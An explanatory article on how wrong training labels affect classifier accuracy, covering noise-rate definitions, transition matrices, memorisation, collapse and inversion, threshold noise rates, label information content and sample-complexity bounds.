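# How wrong training labels reduce a classifier's accuracy, and when learning collapses

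## Wrong labels, accuracy and collapse: the basic terms

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. It learns from labeled examples, and in large collections some of the labels are usually wrong. The effect of these errors on accuracy varies widely. In *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) deliberately mislabeled half the training examples in several datasets. The trained model still got 88 percent right on a task with 20 classes, but only 50 percent, no better than chance, on a task with two. The two-class task was already hard (the model got only 67 percent right with a tenth of the labels wrong), but the number of classes probably explains most of the gap. With two classes, mislabeling half the examples splits each class evenly between the right label and the wrong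 one. With 20, the wrong labels can be spread over many classes, so the right label is still the most common.

### What a classifier learns from

Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, write the training set as a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and y is its label. The classifier is a function that turns an input into a class. Training adjusts the function's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its answers fit the pairs. A test set is a second list of pairs not used in training. Accuracy on the test set is the share of the classifier's answers that match the labels, and it estimates how well the classifier will do on new inputs.

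The loss measures how badly an answer fits its label. Most classifiers assign a probability to every class, and the most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the label. A model that assigns the label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that assigns it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the whole training set, usually in many passes, called epochs. Training does not check whether a label is right. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", its loss falls only as the model raises the probability of "dog".

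Neural networks compute their answers in layers. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) train a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its first layer turns the 784 pixels of an image into 512 numbers, the second turns those into another 512, and the last uses those to predict the class by computing ten scores, one per digit. The two sets of 512 numbers are the hidden representation of the image. A network's answers can be wrong while its representation still separates the classes.

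### Noise rate, kinds of noise and the transition matrix

The label recorded in the dataset is the given label, and the correct one is the true label. The noise rate, written η in formulas, is the share of training examples on which the two differ. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports noise rates for several real datasets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, three versions of the human-supplied labels have noise rates of 9.0, 17.2 and 40.2 percent. The web labels of Food-101N, a set of food pictures, have a noise rate of 18.4 percent.

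The noise rate η does not specify how the wrong labels are distributed among the classes. Under uniform noise, often called symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, so with K classes an example has probability η/(K − 1) of receiving each particular wrong label. Under class-dependent noise, often called asymmetric or class-conditional noise, the choice of wrong label depends only on the true class. Experimenters often simulate it by relabelling some trucks as automobiles and some deer as horses. In pair-flip noise, its most concentrated form, all mislabelled examples of a class receive the same wrong label.

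In feature-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the example itself. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) studies this noise because ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to be mislabeled than clear ones, even within one class.

Human labelling errors are not spread uniformly across the wrong classes. In CIFAR-100N, a human-labelled dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups of five, Li and colleagues found that 35 percent of the wrong labels were from the same group as the true class. Under uniform noise, the figure would be about 4 percent, since only four of the 99 wrong classes are in that group.

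A transition matrix describes noise that depends only on the true class. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i has the given label j. Here are three matrices for cats, dogs and foxes. Each cell lists the probabilities of the given labels "cat", "dog" and "fox", in that order.

| True class | Uniform | Pair-flip | Uneven class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
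| cat | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 |
| dog | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 |
| fox | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.30, 0, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 |

Each diagonal entry of a matrix is the share of a class that is labeled correctly. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) defines the noise rate η as one minus the average of these entries, each weighted by how common its class is. When the classes are equally common, all three matrices have η = 0.30; for the uneven one, the calculation is 1 − (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3. With 50 percent cats, 30 percent dogs and 20 percent foxes, the uneven matrix has η = 0.24, although the error rate within each class is unchanged.

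Reading down a column shows how reliable a given label is. With 1,000 animals of each class and the uneven matrix, the label "dog" is given to 100 cats, 700 dogs and 400 foxes, so it is right 58 percent of the time. The label "fox" is given to 100 dogs and 500 foxes, so it is right 83 percent of the time. "Fox" is the most reliable label in the set, even though foxes are mislabelled most often.

Feature-dependent noise has no single matrix of this sort, since in principle every example has its own row.

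### Three ways of counting the same noise

Two papers that both report 50 percent noise may have used quite different training data. Some papers define the noise rate as the share of labels that are actually wrong. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), for example, a corrupted label always moves to a class other than the true one, so the reported rate η is this share.

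Other papers count all the labels they redraw, whether or not the new label is wrong. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each label a set probability of being replaced by a random class. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) does the same and notes that the random class can be the correct one. This happens one time in K, where K is the number of classes, so redrawing a share ρ of the labels makes a share ρ(K − 1)/K of all labels wrong. With ten classes, redrawing 50 percent of the labels makes 45 percent wrong.

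*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) keeps every clean label and adds α randomly labelled examples for each one, rather than using either measure. With ten classes and α = 100, every 101 labels include, on average, 11 right ones: the clean label and ten random labels that happen to be right. The other 90, or 89.1 percent, are wrong. Labelling all 101 examples at random would give an average of 10.1 right labels. The paper's best network still classified more than 90 percent of MNIST test digits correctly.

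| What the paper reports | Share actually wrong (η) | Example with 10 classes | Same example with 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels wrong, η | η | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| Share of labels redrawn, ρ | ρ(K − 1)/K | 50% → 45% | 50% → 25% |
| Random labels per clean label, α | α(K − 1) / (K(1 + α)) | α = 100 → 89.1% | α = 100 → 49.5% |

Confusing the two meanings of a noise rate matters most in the two-class column. Fifty percent noise there can mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, which a model may well tolerate, or that half are wrong, which is the hopeless case in the experiment of Mercier and colleagues. With ten classes, redrawing never makes more than 90 percent of the labels wrong, even if every label is redrawn.

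Even after α is converted to η, two experiments with the same η can differ in how many clean labels the model trains on. Adding random labels leaves that number unchanged, while replacing labels reduces it.

Papers define symmetric noise inconsistently, so it helps to check which definition a paper used. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* (2020) notes that earlier work has two definitions. Cordeiro and Carneiro name both but give the same per-class probability, η/(K − 1), for each. That is wrong when the true class is among the options, because the K probabilities then add up to more than η. The correct probability in that case is η/K.

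### Clean accuracy and noisy accuracy

Wrong labels in the test set distort the score as well. Clean accuracy compares a model's answers with the true labels, and noisy accuracy compares them with given labels that may be wrong. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, illustrate the gap with eight images from a web collection of chihuahuas, four of which show muffins. A classifier that recognises every real chihuahua has a clean accuracy of 100 percent and a noisy accuracy of 50 percent. (Muffins in a dog dataset have no correct class at all, a situation Cordeiro and Carneiro call open-set noise.)

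Under uniform noise one can work out exactly how much the test set hides. Let A be the clean accuracy. A right answer matches the given label whenever that label is right, which happens with probability 1 − η. A wrong answer matches only when the label is wrong in the same way, which has probability η/(K − 1). So

noisy accuracy = A(1 − η) + (1 − A) · η/(K − 1).

With ten classes and η = 0.8, a perfect model scores 20 percent against the noisy labels and a model that guesses scores 10 percent, a difference of only ten points. A model that predicts the true class 90 percent of the time scores 18.9 percent, and someone who saw only that score would probably reject the model.

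Wrong test labels distort the ranking of models less than their measured accuracy. Under uniform noise, as long as the true class remains the likeliest label, the model with the higher clean accuracy also has the higher noisy accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved a related result for class-dependent noise. If the correct label stays more common within each class than any single wrong label, no classifier can exceed an accuracy of 1 − η on noisy data, and a classifier that approaches this ceiling approaches perfect clean accuracy. A noisy test set can therefore be used to choose between models. This is less reliable on finite benchmarks with real errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) reports label errors in the test sets of ten standard benchmarks. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, if mislabelled test examples were just 6 percent more prevalent, the smaller network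 ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

The ranking argument fails altogether when training and test labels share a systematic error so common that wrong labels outnumber correct ones. Suppose 70 percent of dogs are labeled "fox" in both sets. A model that learns to answer "fox" for every dog scores 70 percent on the dogs by the noisy test labels and 0 percent by the true ones. In *TrustNet* (2020), as the noise rate rises, clean accuracy falls almost in a straight line, while noisy accuracy falls and then climbs again, because the wrong labels have become the majority and the model predicts them well. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a real document collection with 400,000 labels, found errors that recur in the same direction in the training, validation and test splits, so a model learns these errors and is marked correct for repeating them on the test set.

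The error shared by training and test labels is sometimes minor. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), both sets of labels come from the same generator. Also counting a second, independent labeller's answers as correct would raise the model's accuracy only from 86.9 to 88.0 percent.

### Memorisation, collapse and inversion

Memorisation, collapse and inversion can all leave a model with poor clean accuracy but excellent accuracy on its own training labels. The runs below show that training accuracy is a poor guide to clean accuracy.

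| Failure | Training labels | Accuracy on the training labels | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | MNIST, 40% wrong, uniform (Baygorrea and Gomes) | 98.7% | 65.9% |
| Collapse | CIFAR-10, all labels redrawn (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% | 9.8% |
| Inversion | MNIST, every label wrong, uniform (Baygorrea and Gomes) | 96.2% | 0.5% |

Memorisation means that the model fits individual wrong labels and repeats them, which takes time. After five epochs, the network in the first row gave the true class for about 96 percent of the mislabelled digits, and its test accuracy was near its peak of 96.5 percent. After 200 epochs, it gave the wrong label for 98 percent of those digits, and its test accuracy had fallen to about two thirds, still far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The sign of memorisation is that test accuracy falls from a good early score while training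 accuracy keeps rising. By then, comparing predictions with training labels no longer reveals most of the wrong labels. Li and colleagues found that models that had fitted their wrong labels disagreed with 0.0 to 1.9 percent of the given labels when 8 to 58 percent were wrong.

A collapsed model predicts the true class no better than a rule that ignores the input. The two failures can occur together, as in the second row, where the network had memorised its entire training set but learned nothing that carried over to new images. With K balanced classes, a collapsed model has chance accuracy, 1/K. With unbalanced classes, it can score higher. If 83 percent of the examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class has collapsed but still scores 83 percent.

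Inversion is accuracy below chance in a model that has learned a pattern of wrong labels. In the third row, every training label is wrong. The network learned to avoid the true class and was right on 0.5 percent of test digits. When Baygorrea and Gomes instead redrew every label from all ten classes, the same network scored 10.1 percent. Both experiments could be called "100 percent noise". On a scale where 1 means knowing the true class exactly, the inverted network's predictions carried 0.040 of information about that class, against 0.002 with the redrawn labels. Knowing for certain one class that the digit is not would be worth 0.046, so the network had learned most of the information such labels contain.

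A score below chance does not prove inversion. On a third task, telling anomalies from normal signals, the two-class model of Mercier and colleagues scored 17 percent with half its labels wrong. The paper's other figures fit collapse better than inversion, with the model giving every input the rarer class. Accuracy on each true class separately would show which one occurred, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 100 percent on one class and 0 on the other, while an inverted model does badly on both.

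## Working out the noise rate at which labels stop identifying the right class

A model with enough data can learn the right answer as long as the true class is the most common label among examples of that class. Above a threshold noise rate, a wrong label is more common than the right one. Anyone who knows the transition matrix can calculate this threshold before training a model.

### Deriving the threshold

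Take one input, and let pᵢ be the probability that its true class is i. For a clear photograph of a cat, p is 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. Write Tᵢⱼ for the probability, from the transition matrix, that true class i gets label j. Any true class can produce the label j, so the probability of seeing that label is a sum over the true classes:

qⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢTᵢⱼ.

The training set contains evidence only about the q's. A model that minimises cross-entropy on unlimited data learns them exactly and predicts the class with the largest q.

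Suppose first that the classes are separable, meaning that each input can belong to only one class. Then only one term of the sum is nonzero, so for an input of true class i, qⱼ is Tᵢⱼ. The model is right if the diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ is the largest in its row. A matrix is called diagonally dominant if this holds for every row. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that, with separable classes, the noise leaves the best possible rule unchanged if and only if the matrix is diagonally dominant. *LiLAW* (2025), which presents a method for weighting training examples, points out that this condition is weaker than requiring most labels to be right.

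Under uniform noise the diagonal entry is 1 − η and every other entry is η/(K − 1). The condition is

1 − η > η/(K − 1).

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 gives K − 1 − (K − 1)η > η, so K − 1 > Kη, and therefore η < (K − 1)/K.

Under pair-flip noise, all the wrong labels for a class go to one other class. The correct label is then the most common one only if 1 − η > η, so the threshold is 1/2 for any number of classes. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over s other classes, each gets η/s, and the condition 1 − η > η/s simplifies to η < s/(s + 1). Pair-flip noise is the case s = 1, and uniform noise is the case s = K − 1.

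| Where the wrong labels go | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other classes equally (uniform) | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Five other classes equally | – | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Two other classes equally | – | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| One other class (pair-flip) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With ten classes and 60 percent of the labels wrong, uniform noise leaves the true class with 40 percent of the labels and each wrong class with 6.7 percent, a ratio of six to one. Under pair-flip noise, the true class also has 40 percent, but a single wrong class has the other 60 percent, so a model that learns the noisy labels perfectly and predicts the most likely one will get every example wrong. With 1,000 classes and 99 percent uniform noise, the true class has 1 percent of the labels and each wrong class has about 0.1 percent, which is still a ratio of ten to one.

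Real transition matrices are rarely this regular, so checking each class separately is safer. Let r be the share of a class's errors that go to its most common wrong label. The true class stays ahead while the error rate within that class is below 1/(1 + r). In the uneven matrix for cats, dogs and foxes given earlier, all the wrong labels on cats are "dog", so r = 1 and the limit for cats is 50 percent. For dogs, r is two thirds and the limit is 60 percent. For foxes, r is four fifths and the limit is 55.6 percent, slightly above their current error rate of 50 percent. If another tenth of the foxes were mislabeled as dogs, the fox row would be 0.10, 0.50, 0.40, and an ideal learner would call every fox a dog. If the classes were equally common, only a third of all labels would then be wrong.

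The overall noise rate η can be low even when a model loses a whole class. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, nine of them with clean labels, and slightly more than half of the tenth class's examples share the same wrong label. Then η is only just over 5 percent, but a model trained on the dataset will never predict the tenth class.

### Why the ideal curve is a step, and what experiments show

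With separable classes and unlimited data, an ideal learner has 100 percent clean accuracy as long as the true class is the most common label, however small its lead. Just past the threshold, another label is more common and accuracy drops to 0. The learner has chance accuracy only at the threshold itself, where the leading classes tie and it has to guess among them.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derive the same thresholds, which they call tipping points, but they draw a smooth S-shaped curve through them. Their theorem for uniform noise is

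clean accuracy ≈ m / (1 + bᶻ), with z = K/(K − 1) · (2m − 1) · (η − (K − 1)/K),

where m is the average probability of the true class without noise. For noise that spreads over s classes, s + 1 replaces K throughout.

The curve is smooth because the proof approximates the step of picking the largest probability, an all-or-nothing operation that is awkward to handle in algebra. It uses a softmax instead, which gives each class a share proportional to b raised to the power of its probability. As b increases, the most probable class gets a larger share and the curve comes closer to the step. Oyen and colleagues draw their curve with m = 0.9 and b = e⁵⁰. With ten classes and η = 0.8, that gives an accuracy of 89 percent, while b = e¹⁰ gives 64 percent. The data do not determine b, so the formula cannot predict how gradually a real model's accuracy will decline.

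The accuracy the formula gives at the threshold is also wrong when there are more than two classes. At that noise rate, every class is equally common among the given labels, whatever the true class, so no learner can average better than 10 percent in this example. The formula gives half of m, or 45 percent, because its proof counts one rival class instead of K − 1. It estimates reasonably well where accuracy falls, but it describes the shape of the fall poorly.

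The experiments support the calculated threshold. Oyen and colleagues generated two-dimensional points from up to ten bell-shaped clusters, some overlapping and some well separated, with 100 training examples per class. They trained a small network (two hidden layers of ten units) five times for each setting, at noise rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Clean accuracy held up and then dropped steeply. Under uniform noise, the noise rate at which it dropped depended on the number of classes. Under class-dependent noise, it depended on the spread s instead, and was 0.5 when s = 1. Tests with five-dimensional data and up to 50 classes gave the same pattern.

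They then moved to photographs, training a larger network on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels drawn from the one, two or five most similar-looking classes. They compared only training methods designed to resist noise. The figures below are for one of them, MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Spread of wrong labels | Threshold | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.6 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
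| One class | 50% | 90.6% | 77.8% | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| Two classes | 66.7% | 90.5% | 86.3% | 64.3% | 4.6% |
| Five classes | 83.3% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 76.0% | 28.2% |

The collapse happens at higher noise rates as the spread grows, consistent with the formula s/(s + 1). But accuracy starts to fall before the threshold instead of dropping all at once there. In the last row, it is already down to 28 percent at η = 0.8, a little below the threshold. Several scores past the threshold are below the 10 percent expected from guessing, which is a sign of inversion.

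Plain training, with no protection against noise, gives similar results. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained networks this way on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under uniform noise, accuracy fell very slowly up to a noise rate of 90 percent. Under pair-flip noise, the networks could be trained successfully up to the limit of 50 percent. An earlier guarantee, for networks whose training is stopped early, covered noise rates only up to 1/(4(K − 1)) for K classes, or 2.8 percent for ten classes. *Label Noise* reports sudden drops in accuracy at the same noise rates, 50 percent for a simple two-class model and 90 percent for a small network on MNIST.

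### Ambiguous inputs and unequal flip rates

Many inputs are not certain to belong to one class. A blurred photograph might be a dog with probability 0.6 and a fox with probability 0.4, and the best possible classifier answers "dog". Uniform noise does not disturb this. Substituting the uniform matrix into the sum for q gives

qₖ = η/(K − 1) + pₖ · (1 − Kη/(K − 1)).

The noise multiplies every class's p by the same factor and adds the same constant. Below the threshold that factor is positive, so the classes keep their order and the most probable class does not change. This is the core of the proof by Priebe and colleagues. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) extends the limit of (K − 1)/K to another family of training objectives.

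*Label Noise* proves that uniform noise below (K − 1)/K is the only kind that leaves the most probable class unchanged for every possible distribution of inputs. When two classes are nearly tied, noise that favours one of them even slightly can change which is more probable. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates inputs whose most probable class changes under the noise from those whose most probable class stays the same. Ambiguous inputs are the most likely to change, even when the noise matrix is diagonally dominant.

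Suppose the flip rates are unequal, with 30 percent of cats labeled "dog" and 10 percent of dogs labeled "cat". Both rates are below one half, so the model still classifies clear photographs correctly. But a photograph that shows a cat with probability 0.6 gets the label "cat" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the model predicts "dog". It predicts "cat" only when the probability of a cat exceeds two thirds.

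Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 result by the statistician Gábor Lugosi on the cost. If a and b are the two flip rates, both below one half, and the learner does not know them, its error approaches the lowest possible error multiplied by

1 + 2|a − b| / (1 − 2·max(a, b)).

With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the multiple is 2. This is better read as an upper bound, although Priebe and colleagues give it as the exact limit. The error doubles only in the worst case, when all the uncertain photographs have a cat probability just under two thirds. If the classes are separable, the lowest possible error is zero, so the upper bound is also zero.

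Someone who knows the noise rates can avoid the loss altogether by answering "cat" whenever the model gives that label a probability above 40 percent. This threshold is right because an example with an even chance of being a cat has a 40 percent chance of being labeled "cat".

The same correction can work after one class has passed its threshold. If 60 percent of cats are labelled "dog" and, as before, 10 percent of dogs are labelled "cat", an ideal model answers "dog" for everything and has collapsed. But it gives "cat" a probability of 40 percent for cats and 10 percent for dogs, so a cut-off of 25 percent separates them perfectly. Such a cut-off exists as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 100 percent. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) bases its method on a similar condition, that each given label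 is more probable for its own class than for any other, and this example meets it.

### How much information one label carries

A learner can therefore fail even when its labels still carry information, and that information can be measured separately. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding work of information theory. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers, so a correct label in a balanced two-class task carries exactly one bit.

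Shannon's example is a line that transmits 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. Subtracting the errors would suggest a rate of 990 bits a second. That is too high, since the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. At an error rate of one half, subtraction would credit the line with 500 bits a second when the receiver might as well flip a coin. The right correction is the uncertainty that remains about the original symbol after seeing the received one. For an error rate η this is

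h(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η),

which comes to 0.081 bits at 1 percent, so the line really carries 919 bits a second.

A two-class label that is wrong with probability η is like a communication line that flips each bit with probability η, and it carries 1 − h(η) bits about the true class, where h is the binary entropy. With K balanced classes and uniform noise, a label carries log₂ K − h(η) − η log₂(K − 1) bits. The last term accounts for the uncertainty about which other class is the true one when the label is wrong. Under pair-flip noise with three or more classes, a wrong label can come from only one other class, so that term disappears and the label carries log₂ K − h(η) bits.

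| Noise rate η | 2 classes | 10 classes, uniform | 10 classes, pair-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.322 | 3.322 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 2.536 | 2.853 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 1.490 | 2.441 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 1.083 | 2.351 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.903 | 2.329 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.737 | 2.322 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.449 | 2.351 |
| 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.064 | 2.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0 | 2.853 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.152 | 3.322 |

In the two-class column, a label loses almost half its information when 10 percent of labels are wrong, and 97 percent of it when 40 percent are wrong. The ideal step curve shows no loss of accuracy at either rate because it assumes there are always enough labels to make up for their poor quality.

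These quantities can predict training results. *Who Said What* (2017), a paper about learning from doctors who disagree, includes a test on MNIST with labels that were right only 20 percent of the time (the row for η = 0.8). Each such label carries about one fiftieth of the information in a correct one, so 60,000 of them should be worth 1,148 clean labels. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results.

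Under uniform noise, labels carry no information about the true class at the threshold, but under pair-flip noise they still carry some. With ten classes, a pair-flip label at the 50 percent threshold narrows the true class down to two and carries 2.3 of the original 3.3 bits. A plain learner fails beyond that threshold because it treats the most frequent label as the true class. Someone who knows that the errors always run from one class to the next could still work out the true class. So a model that fails on pair-flip data may have been trained on labels that contain most of the information it needed.

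### Always-wrong labels and inversion

Labels become more informative again past the threshold. A two-class label that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because swapping the names recovers the right class. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* treats such a change as distortion, which the receiver can undo whenever no two original signals produce the same received one. Pair-flip noise at 100 percent can also be undone, because it only renames the classes. Feng and colleagues prove that a noisy label is less informative than a clean one unless the noise matrix only renames the classes or leaves them unchanged.

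With ten classes and uniform noise, a label that is always wrong rules out one class, which gives log₂(10/9), or 0.152, bits of information about the right one. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017) studies training on such labels, on the grounds that naming a class an example does not belong to takes less work than naming the right one.

This explains inversion. When every label is wrong, the true class gets none of the labels for its examples, and each of the other nine classes gets 1/9 of them. An ordinary model learns these frequencies and picks one of the nine wrong classes, which is why the MNIST network described earlier scored only 0.5 percent. The effect is milder just past the threshold, but the true class still comes last. At η = 0.95 it has 5 percent of the labels, and each of the other classes has 10.6 percent.

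Above the threshold, one can still identify the right class from the model's output, because it is the class with the lowest probability. The factor 1 − Kη/(K − 1) is negative there, which reverses the order of the classes. Since the factor is zero only at the threshold itself, one can work back from noisy to true probabilities on either side, although Priebe and colleagues write that this is possible only below the threshold.

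Forward correction is a common way to build the reversal into training. It multiplies the model's predicted probabilities by the transition matrix before comparing them with the given labels, so that the model can learn to predict the true classes. For labels that are always wrong, the diagonal of that matrix is zero. Estimating the other entries usually takes some correct labels, often two to five per class according to *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026).

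### What the threshold takes for granted

The simple formulas assume balanced noise, with the same error rate and the same spread of errors in every class. Otherwise, each class has its own limit. If the errors also depend on the input, the limit varies with the input too, and noise concentrated on particular inputs can do damage at low overall rates or do less damage than the overall rate suggests. For a set of CIFAR-10 labels in which 40.2 percent are wrong, *Label Noise* estimates that the noise changes the most probable class for at most about 4 percent of the images.

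They also assume a learner that finds the best rule. For Priebe and colleagues, this means that the model's probabilities must converge to the true frequencies of the given labels as the data grow. Some networks provably do so under suitable training. The networks in their experiments had no such guarantee but still reached the limit, so the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary. It still matters, because AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules into one vote, tolerates heavy uniform noise if training stops at a suitable point but is very sensitive to the same noise without a convergence guarantee. Large networks can also memorise the noisy labels instead of learning their frequencies. Even when Feng and colleagues gave forward correction the exact transition matrix, accuracy peaked early and then fell to the level of uncorrected training.

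Unlimited data is the least realistic assumption. Suppose a two-class model can give only one answer for a whole group of similar photographs, and it picks the majority label. If each label has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, the majority label is right 68 percent of the time in a group of five and 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. At 45 percent, it is right only 84 percent of the time even in a group of 101. With finite data, accuracy therefore falls gradually before the noise rate reaches the threshold, and the less data there is, the earlier the decline begins.

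## Working out how much more data noisy labels demand

Below the threshold, noise leaves the best rule unchanged but shrinks the true class's lead. Random variation in a limited sample can hide a small lead, but more labels average out that variation, so extra data can make up for the noise.

### Many labels for one example

Suppose m people label the same photograph in a two-class task and the majority decides. Each person is wrong independently with probability η, which is below one half. On average the right label leads by m(1 − 2η) votes, and the random variation in that lead is at most about √m votes. The ratio of the lead to √m is √m(1 − 2η), which grows slowly as labels are added. If noise halves 1 − 2η, it takes four times as many labels to restore the same ratio.

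Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, turns this into a guarantee. For an average of m independent results between 0 and 1, the chance of exceeding the expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). The vote fails only if the share of wrong labels, which is η on average, reaches one half. Setting t = 1/2 − η gives

probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−m(1 − 2η)²/2).

For a 1 percent error, m must be at least 2 ln(100)/(1 − 2η)², or 9.21/(1 − 2η)².

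| Noise rate η | 1 − 2η | Labels needed, by the bound | Labels needed, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 58 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 231 | 133 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 922 | 539 |

The last column comes from summing the binomial probabilities. The bound gives three times as many labels as needed at 10 percent noise and 1.7 times as many near the threshold. Both columns roughly quadruple between η = 0.4 and η = 0.45, as the formula predicts.

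### The law for a whole classifier

Training sets rarely have many labels for one example. A classifier instead pools the labels of different examples by applying one rule to all of them. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how much more data noisy labels require in this case. Their learner has a finite list of N candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest given labels.

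Take a rule that is wrong on a share d of inputs. It disagrees with a given label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The perfect rule disagrees at rate η, and a rule with error ε disagrees at rate η + ε(1 − 2η). Noise keeps the rules in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them by the factor 1 − 2η. The learner needs enough labels to estimate every rule's disagreement rate to within half a gap. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, derives the sample size this way:

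m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²),

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and η_b is an upper bound on the noise rate, itself below one half.

The theorem holds for two classes when every label flips independently with the same probability and a perfect rule is on the list. It also assumes the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird proved that this search is NP-complete even for rules that just require certain yes/no features to be present, which means no fast general method is known. The formula gives only the number of labels needed, not the computing time.

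In their example, a customs official learning to spot smugglers wants to be 98 percent sure of finding a rule that is right at least 80 percent of the time. With 1,000 candidate rules and no labelling errors, inspecting 55 travelers is enough. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, the formula gives 3,598, and with 40 percent wrong, 14,392. Noise explains only part of the increase from 55, because the formula gives 576 even at η = 0. A tighter bound by Laird grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

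The learner does not need to know the noise rate η in advance, because with enough data the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels is close to η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries an upper bound on η of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half each time, and stops when the lowest disagreement rate is safely below the bound. The number of labels it needs also grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², apart from a logarithmic factor. Diochnos shows that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements takes no more labels when an adversary decides which ones to flip, provided that the adversary gets the chance to flip each label with a fixed probability below one half.

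### Why a better method cannot avoid the cost

Lower bounds mostly rule out a learner that needs fewer labels. These bounds depend on the variety of the candidate rules, measured by their VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. When the list of rules is infinite, d replaces ln N. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that minimising disagreements takes on the order of d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) labels, up to logarithmic factors, and that this cannot be significantly improved.

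*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a lower bound for every learner. If the rules have VC dimension d + 1, with d sufficiently large, the number of examples must be at least a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

for every ε below 1/20, every δ below 1/2 and every η between 0 and 1/2. The theorem is about quantum learners, which receive the noisy examples as quantum states. Ordinary learners cannot do better, because measuring such a state produces an ordinary noisy example.

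Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, obtained a slightly higher bound by comparing the information a learner needs about which rule is right with the small amount each noisy label provides. Their theorem covers rules that mark up to k intervals on the line from 0 to 1, with inputs spread uniformly along it, ε below 1/16, and a noise rate that stays a fixed distance from 0 and from 1. The learner then needs at least a constant times d log(1/ε)/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples. An upper bound based on Laird's work matches this, apart from the dependence on δ. The lower bound without noise has no logarithm, so noise probably increases the data needed by slightly more than the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² when the learner must find a very accurate rule.

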